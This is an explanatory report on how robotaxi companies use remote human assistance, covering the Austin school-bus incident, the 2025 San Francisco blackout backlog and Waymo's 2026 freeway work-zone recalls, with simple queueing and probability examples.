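Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described GM as closely involved in trying to return the robotaxis to the streets. GM later shut down the robotaxi programme.

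## Remote advice to driverless cars

The Cruise car drove off without asking anyone, so its remote staff had no chance to stop it. Robotaxi companies mostly use remote staff for slower problems, where the car can wait for an answer or keep driving safely without one. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how this help works. Aurora, a driverless truck company, replied that its remote specialists can give only information or advice, much as a dispatcher helps a human driver (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Five of the other companies described similar limits, but Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely in rare cases.

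### One request at Waymo

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the car's automated driving system contacts a remote agent when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently continue alone. Software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that kind of task. Agents don't watch cars between requests, so they have to work out each scene from scratch.

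The letter doesn't describe the agent's screen, but two competitors describe theirs. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has a tool that shows staff what the ADS detects, including sounds, and its planned actions. Motional's agents can access the exterior cameras and sensors, but not the cameras or sound inside the car.

The simplest requests at Waymo are checks on whether the car is occupied or clean. In others, a remote agent answers a question about the road or suggests a path around an obstacle. The automated driving system compares the suggested path with its current sensor data and rejects it if it would be unsafe. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent again proposed merging, and the car merged.

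The ADS remains in control while it waits for an answer. If a truck blocking the lane pulls away, for instance, the car can continue without advice. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

After a collision, an alert should reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds so they can confirm the crash, but Waymo designed the car to pull over with or without their confirmation. Cruise's crash showed how dangerous pulling over can be when someone is under the car, and Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how its cars make sure no one is there.

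Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student who had crossed quickly between queuing vehicles. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

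### Suggesting a path and correcting the object list

Motional's agents mainly help cars choose a path. For example, a car that reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked section. The automated driving system checks its surroundings again before moving and does not proceed if an object is in the path.

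Johannes Feiler and Frank Diermeyer of the Technical University of Munich have proposed that the operator help at an earlier stage, perception. The operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings, for instance by marking a plastic bag as something the car can drive over. The ADS then plans its own path using the corrected model.

This method has the same weakness as AutoAgent0's option of deleting objects. A Motional car can reject a path through a pedestrian who is still on its list of objects, but if an operator mistakes a crouching person for a bag and removes them from the list, the planner will no longer avoid them.

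A wrong answer can also get past the car's checks. The car keeps the same list of objects but may apply the wrong traffic rule. For example, a car must stop for a school bus that is loading children but may drive past the same bus when its signals are off.

### What the seven companies allow

The table combines the companies' letters with delay figures from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which obtained several of the figures in follow-up correspondence. The delays are for sending data in one direction and don't include the time an agent needs to understand the scene.

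| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Not described |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Car moves to or stays in a safe position and stops |
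| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not described |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths, prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Car looks for a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | At worst 333 ms | Car can pull over by itself |

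Markey's office points out that these fallbacks assume the car can reach a safe place without advice. That may not be true if the car asked for help because it couldn't find a way out of a blocked lane. Motional sends field staff when nobody can solve the problem remotely, and the car stays stopped until they arrive.

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for field staff or first responders. An employee can take control only if the automated driving system grants access and the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, though elsewhere in its letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection and the car's condition. It then limits the car's acceleration and caps its speed at 10 mph. Staff can also nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed.

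Waymo says nobody can remotely drive its cars, but a US-based response team has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Whether this counts as advice depends on how much the ADS still decides, and Waymo doesn't say in the letter whether the car can reject the prompt.

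The low speed limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake, but it also keeps the car in the lane for longer. At 2 mph, a car that is 10 metres from the shoulder takes about 11 seconds to reach it. A vehicle approaching from behind at 29 m/s (about 65 mph) covers 325 metres in that time. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, the same move would take just over 2 seconds.

### Delay in remote driving and in advice

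A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the car. The last column below assumes a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction and one second for the driver to react.

| Speed | Distance travelled in 250 ms | Distance travelled before braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 6.7 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 20.1 m |

At 10 mph, braking at 5 m/s² would add 2 metres, bringing the total to almost 9 metres. A remote driver could therefore hit a person who stepped out 5 metres ahead unless the ADS braked first. Tesla says it performs remote actions within a "carefully validated safety envelope", but the safeguards it lists don't include automatic braking for obstacles.

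The scene around a stopped car can change while the car waits for advice. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves less than 40 centimetres in a quarter of a second, but could walk 39 metres in the 26 seconds that the simulated operator of Le Large and colleagues needed. An answer that was correct when the agent looked may be wrong by the time the car moves, so the car has to check again or discard old advice. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands.

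Markey's office argues that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when a car in sudden danger needs guidance. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo replies that agents aren't there to help avoid collisions in real time. That is reasonable for a stopped car. A car still moving at 30 mph would travel 134 metres while waiting 10 seconds for advice, and cutting the transmission time by 100 milliseconds would reduce that distance by less than 2 metres.

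Markey had also asked how long the car waits in total, from its request until a person responds and from that response until the car acts. Waymo said only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and gave no worst case. The figures it published in milliseconds cover the smaller part of the delay.

### Seventy agents and an undisclosed number of requests

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines.

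This is close to the ratio of one operator to 40 cars in Nissan's patent. But the single car in the patent's three-hour drive needed about 19 minutes of help. If Waymo's cars needed help as often, and only half of them were on the road, each agent would have more than two hours of work every hour. The cars must therefore need help less often, or the agents must answer requests much faster than Nissan's did. A pool of agents large enough for an ordinary day could still be too small if many cars need help at once.

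The staffing figures set only a loose limit on the number of requests. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure) and agents answered requests nonstop, they could answer one for every 2.8 miles driven. If they were busy only a tenth of the time, they would answer one for every 28 miles.

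None of the seven companies would disclose the rate of requests for remote advice. Waymo called it confidential and argued that the number of requests isn't a useful measure of performance, because the cars resolve most requests on their own. May Mobility said such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Markey's office sees the refusals as hiding how autonomous the cars are.

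Waymo has a point about raw request counts, since a cautious car that requests help too often may be safer than one that never does. But Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would not have the same problem. The companies didn't disclose that either. It would also help to know how often agents give wrong answers.

Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The company credits improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't measure the total number of interactions. The total would have fallen by almost 90% if requests of other kinds had stayed constant, but it could also have stayed the same if other problems had replaced the obstacles.

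### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

In one case in Austin, Texas, an agent gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the bus's cameras. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. No barrier divided the road, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

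An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five were not Waymo's. There was no crash.

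Investigators haven't yet explained why the agent answered "No". The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so it isn't clear from the answer which the agent got wrong. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection had left the agent with outdated information. An ordinary network delay is an unlikely explanation. The car was standing still, and at least one vehicle passed the bus between the question and the answer, so a picture 150 milliseconds old would have shown almost the same scene.

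Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing agents abroad who need only a local driving licence. Waymo is the only one of the seven with overseas staff. The agent who made this mistake was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain it. Markey's office asks whether that agent held a US licence, but the answer is in neither its report nor the preliminary account.

Markey had asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none. On 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo declined to answer because it considered such information confidential. The NTSB published its account two weeks later.

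### The recall and the later violations

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before this incident, and Waymo had traced some of those cases to its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 3,067 vehicles. Their automated driving system has features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the system sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

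Waymo engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for an active school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete.

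The recall report doesn't mention remote advice, and its explanation differs from the January account, in which the car stopped, sent a question to a remote agent and moved after receiving the wrong answer. Fixing the software's tendency to clear the road would not prevent an agent from misreading a bus.

The violations continued after the update. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district said Waymo refused its request to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. Two days after the January incident, another car passed a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case on 25 March, when children were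 boarding.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the repair had worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. It also reports that the Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

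Those incidents may have several causes. The NTSB has described a wrong answer from an agent only in the January incident, so the others aren't evidence of bad remote advice. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the incidents that followed the repair. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's separate investigation to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of school bus violations in Austin during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. These totals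 don't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than people, because we don't know how many buses each group encountered.

### Can a car reject the wrong answer?

All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if a specialist doesn't respond, and cites an industry guideline under which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions.

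Aurora's requirement covers missing advice, which is easier to deal with than wrong advice, because a car that receives no answer can stay where it is, while one that is wrongly told "No" may move. Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that remote assistants have a safety role even when they don't steer. The Austin case supports him, because the car was obeying the law until the agent answered.

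The companies' assurance is strongest for suggested paths, which the car can compare with what its sensors detect. It is weaker for questions, because the car asks about something it can't settle confidently itself. Suppose the ADS gives a 70% probability that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time (both figures are invented). After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

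(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%

The car would have good reason to trust the agent over its own estimate. But if agents were wrong 10% of the time in scenes that had already confused the software, the result would be about 21%. How much the car should trust an agent therefore depends on the agents' error rate on difficult questions, which Waymo hasn't published. In 2025, the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry guideline. According to Waymo, the audit examined how agents were trained, how the company carried out its procedures, and whether the work counted as assistance or remote driving. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained, but only once someone has noticed the mistake.

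"Unsafe" can also mean different things. Waymo noted in its recall report that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance still worked while they passed buses. So a car might correctly detect nobody in its path and still break the law. The law requires drivers to stop even when the road looks clear, and one good reason is that a child may run out from behind the bus, too close for a moving car to stop.

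A wrong "No" sent the Waymo car past children boarding a bus. A wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting, so it would make sense to demand more evidence before accepting a "No", for instance by asking a second agent. At the 10% error rate, a second independent "No" would lower the probability of active signals from 21% to about 3%. The benefit would be smaller if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

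## Many cars asking for help at once (San Francisco, 2025)

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Waymo car in Austin got a wrong answer, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and so many Waymo cars asked for help at once that some waited for minutes at junctions before anyone replied.

Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

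### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The last entry comes from the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit (2026) reprinted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already dark |
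| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and then meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
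| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency director remembers problems starting "almost immediately". The car at the substation fits her account, but it may have stopped because of the fire or the traffic.

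Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of about 1.9 stops per car, though some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stuck cars and reported more than 1,500. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of long waits at dark signals. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

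Waymo hasn't said how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how Waymo also withheld the number of stops at a public conference on 9 January. The company released that figure three weeks later. The city's records, which give a few durations, list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, since city staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

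A car waiting for advice does little harm on a quiet street but blocks other traffic in a junction. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

### Why average demand is a poor guide

On an ordinary day, one car asks for help with a double-parked truck and another with a row of cones. These requests are unrelated, so they spread out over time. Suppose 900 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each session with an agent takes 30 seconds. That averages 15 requests a minute, enough to occupy seven or eight agents. Fifteen agents could answer 30 a minute, and random variation would push demand above that in about one minute in 5,000.

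A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to ask for help. If each car now asks again 4 minutes after its last answer, 900 cars will make 200 requests a minute as long as nobody has to wait. Even 70 agents, about as many as Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet, can answer only 140 a minute, so a queue forms.

The queue stops growing at some point, because a car that is waiting doesn't make new requests. Let N be the number of cars, D the driving time between an answer and the next request, s the session time and c the number of agents. The agents' maximum rate is c/s. Once they are all busy, the mean wait W settles near

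W = N / (c/s) − D − s

With 30-second sessions, this gives a wait of 900/140 − 4 − 0.5, or about 1.9 minutes, and with one-minute sessions, 900/70 − 4 − 1, or about 7.9 minutes. Doubling the session time therefore makes the wait four times as long, and sessions could easily get longer when agents have to judge dark, crowded junctions. The number of cars standing still at any moment, either waiting or in a session, rises from about 340 of the 900 with 30-second sessions to about 620 with one-minute sessions.

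The formula also helps explain why a system that worked during smaller power cuts could fail during a large one. With 30-second sessions, 70 agents can keep up with about 630 cars. Beyond that, every 140 extra cars add a minute to the wait.

The example produces 8,400 sessions an hour, many after a wait of about two minutes, while Waymo recorded 1,593 long stops in 11 hours in San Francisco. The real cars must have needed confirmation far less often. But Waymo's agents also had to help cars in other cities, so they could have fallen behind with fewer than 630 cars in the affected area.

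The order in which agents answer requests matters too. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents take requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move because the robotaxi in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Smith speculates that answering requests in a poor order can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause.

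### Four ways to shorten the queue

More agents could prevent a queue. In the example, it would take 100 if sessions last 30 seconds, or 180 if they last one minute. Most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But people called in for a rare emergency will have less practice, so they may make more mistakes like the one in Austin. Remote staff also can't help if the power cut takes down the mobile network.

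Cars could instead decide more often on their own. If each car went 8 minutes between an answer and its next request, instead of 4, the 70 agents could keep up. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been able to proceed without confirmation. But nobody would catch the mistakes a car made on its own. If cars misjudged one crossing in 1,000 (an invented figure), they would make seven mistakes in 7,000 crossings. Police also directed traffic at some junctions that evening, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal.

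A third option is to share one answer among many cars. If an agent's confirmation that a signal has no power also served the next nine cars at that junction, the 200 requests a minute would fall to 20, which ten agents could handle. Waymo has since built a similar feature that lets staff mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

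The danger is that one wrong or outdated answer now reaches every car. The power may return on one street while the region is still marked as dark, or a police officer may arrive after the agent has looked. It would be safer to share only the fact that a signal is dark and have each car check for traffic, pedestrians and police itself.

Finally, the company can take cars off the road before the queue builds. In the example, withdrawing 270 of the 900 cars would be enough. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged. Its managers told city supervisors that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic.

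Withdrawing cars is slow because they must cross the same junctions without working traffic lights to return to a depot. This may be why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service early also removes transport when people may need it to leave an area, and a company that does so for every small power cut will often do it unnecessarily.

Waymo tried withdrawing cars earlier when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams. Reducing the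 fleet limits how many cars can get stuck but doesn't help those already in floodwater.

### People on site

When neither the software nor a remote agent can move a car, somebody has to go to it. Waymo has its own roadside assistance team and pays tow-truck drivers through an app called Honk. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* relays a Washington Post report that drivers get more than $20 for closing a door that a passenger left open, and $60 to $80 for a tow. One operator said his crews could spend "10 minutes to an hour" looking for the car, because Waymo doesn't tell them exactly where it is. During the power cut, local towing companies received a flurry of requests.

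A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars during the power cut, and that first responders had moved a car in two cases (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city's records show at least four such cases.

San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stopped car with hand signals. If that fails, they contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. A remote employee may be able to reposition the car, or can release it for a firefighter to drive away. These steps take firefighters away from the emergency.

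A power cut also makes first responders busier. On 20 December, the city's 911 dispatchers received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day. The fire department's calls rose from a daily average of 507 to 801, partly because people were trapped in lifts. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar problem had occurred in June 2025, when five calls during another emergency took 38 minutes and brought no effective response.

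Police and firefighters also have to move Waymo cars on ordinary days. TechCrunch found at least six instances, according to Briefly's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. In one, in Redwood City, California, the highway patrol had turned all traffic around, but the robotaxi couldn't turn, so a Waymo employee asked for officers to drive it away. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an officer needed nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a garage. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

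### The San Francisco hearing

The day after the Austin shooting, San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo about the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, said first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo's managers apologised and agreed that the company relied on first responders too much, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. They said they had updated the cars, trained more hotline staff and begun sorting problems by urgency.

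Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. He also wouldn't commit to sending the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software, which might have kept cars away from the fire on Grant Avenue. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to the company's use of agents in the Philippines, but Waymo's product director replied that their location had made no difference. This is plausible because an overloaded team would have had a backlog wherever it worked.

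Waymo said after the hearing that it had let emergency workers disengage its cars manually because they had asked for this option, and that it did not intend manual disengagement to be the usual solution, according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*.

### Mass stoppages in 2026

The changes for power cuts did not prevent a different kind of jam on 4 July 2026. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery while idling. A car with a flat battery can't act on a remote agent's answer, so if the queue for help is long enough, a car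 that an agent could have helped remotely may need a tow truck. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns.

In Wuhan, China, the problem seems to have come from the fleet itself. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads, according to a traffic officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026). Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries. One passenger needed half an hour to reach customer service (ForkLog, 2026).

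Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service had mentioned network problems, but Baidu had not yet given an official cause. If the cars had lost their connection, extra remote agents, a shared answer or an order to withdraw would not have helped, and each car would have needed to get out of the traffic on its own.

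## Closed freeway lanes that cars entered (Waymo, 2026)

On American freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars kept driving, often at speed, into lanes that road crews or police had closed, unlike the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan, which stopped where they should have kept moving.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The timeline's spring entries come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the autumn entries come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) and two reports on Waymo's later filings, Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an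 toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and starts returning cars to freeways |
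| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280, and Waymo limits where its cars may use freeways |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a work zone marked with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
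| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo's freeway pause extends to every state |
| 20 November | Waymo announces a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo says freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but Holt (2026) did not report the return until 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers. According to Rivers, on 30 November Waymo still had no final remedy for the second recall and was keeping its cars off freeways.

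### Two causes in the June filing

Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise work zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Either fault can leave the car driving with the planner meant for normal conditions.

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs at the ramps. If the software misses such a sign, its map still shows an open ramp and its sensors detect clear road, so the planner finds a smooth path and follows it. The car never stops, so a rule that calls an operator after a long stop has no effect. A safety layer would detect no obstacle until the car came close to workers or their equipment. Waymo's remote agents don't watch cars between requests, so they wouldn't notice the mistake either.

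The Bay Area incidents also involved the second cause. Planners commonly compare paths by expected cost, and a simple version (with invented figures) shows how a car could choose a closed lane. Let p be the probability that the next lane is closed, C the cost of entering a closed lane, and H the cost of staying beside a hazard, such as a truck drifting out of its lane. The car changes lanes if

p × C < H

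With p = 0.3, C = 100 and H = 40, entering the lane has an expected penalty of 30, which is less than H, so the car drives between the cones. The planner has found an acceptable path, so it does not call a handler. The software may have detected every cone, since the car has to steer between them.

Better recognition could raise p to 0.6, and a stricter priority could raise C to 200. Either change alone would raise the expected cost to 60 and keep the car in its lane. The June software was meant to improve both recognition and the priority. With both changes, the expected cost is 120, so the car would stay in its lane even beside a hazard with a cost of 100. If that hazard is a truck the car can't avoid by braking, an empty closed lane may be safer.

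A car that has entered a closed lane can still detect the closure from the cones, the workers and the lack of other traffic. In May, a couple riding in a Waymo through a San Francisco work zone noticed construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. One of them, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that the car "sped up". Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. The car may have accelerated because the lane was empty, but Waymo has not said why it did.

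The June remedy therefore included backup measures. A car was to slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, and to respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to allow more remote assistance for a car that had entered one. A list of planned closures can reveal a closure that the car's sensors have missed, but it won't include a lane that police close without notice.

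### Familiar objects that close a road

Cones, signs and patrol cars are familiar objects, but their arrangement or movement is unusual here, so these scenes are semantic anomalies.

A line of cones closes a whole lane, but an occupancy grid would show a row of small obstacles with plenty of free space between them. The car has to infer that the gaps are closed too, and that the closure continues beyond the last cone it can detect. Similarly, when a sign says a ramp is closed, the software must read the sign, work out which ramp it applies to, and give it priority over a map that shows the ramp as open.

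A traffic break is harder still because nothing marks the closed area. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how one or more highway patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes. Drivers stay behind them, which opens a gap ahead where crews can clear debris or a crash. A single patrol car fills only one lane at any moment, so software that treats it as a slow vehicle changing lanes will look for a way past on the other side.

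The car on Interstate 280 tried to get past by moving briefly onto the shoulder, but police blocked it, Rivers reports. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anyone, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles. But it could have reached a stretch of road that workers believed was empty.

An exception can also remain in force after the car loses sight of its cause. On 19 November, Waymo filed a separate recall for junctions where a person directs traffic. Tiền Phong describes the crash in May that led to it. A Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer's hand signal, and then crossing vehicles blocked its view of him. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without waiting for a signal and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. As in Tempe, the software had lost information that it still needed.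 The car needed to remember the officer's last command until he gave a new one or somebody confirmed that he had left. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Flooded roads

Another 2026 recall involved an empty Waymo car that drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

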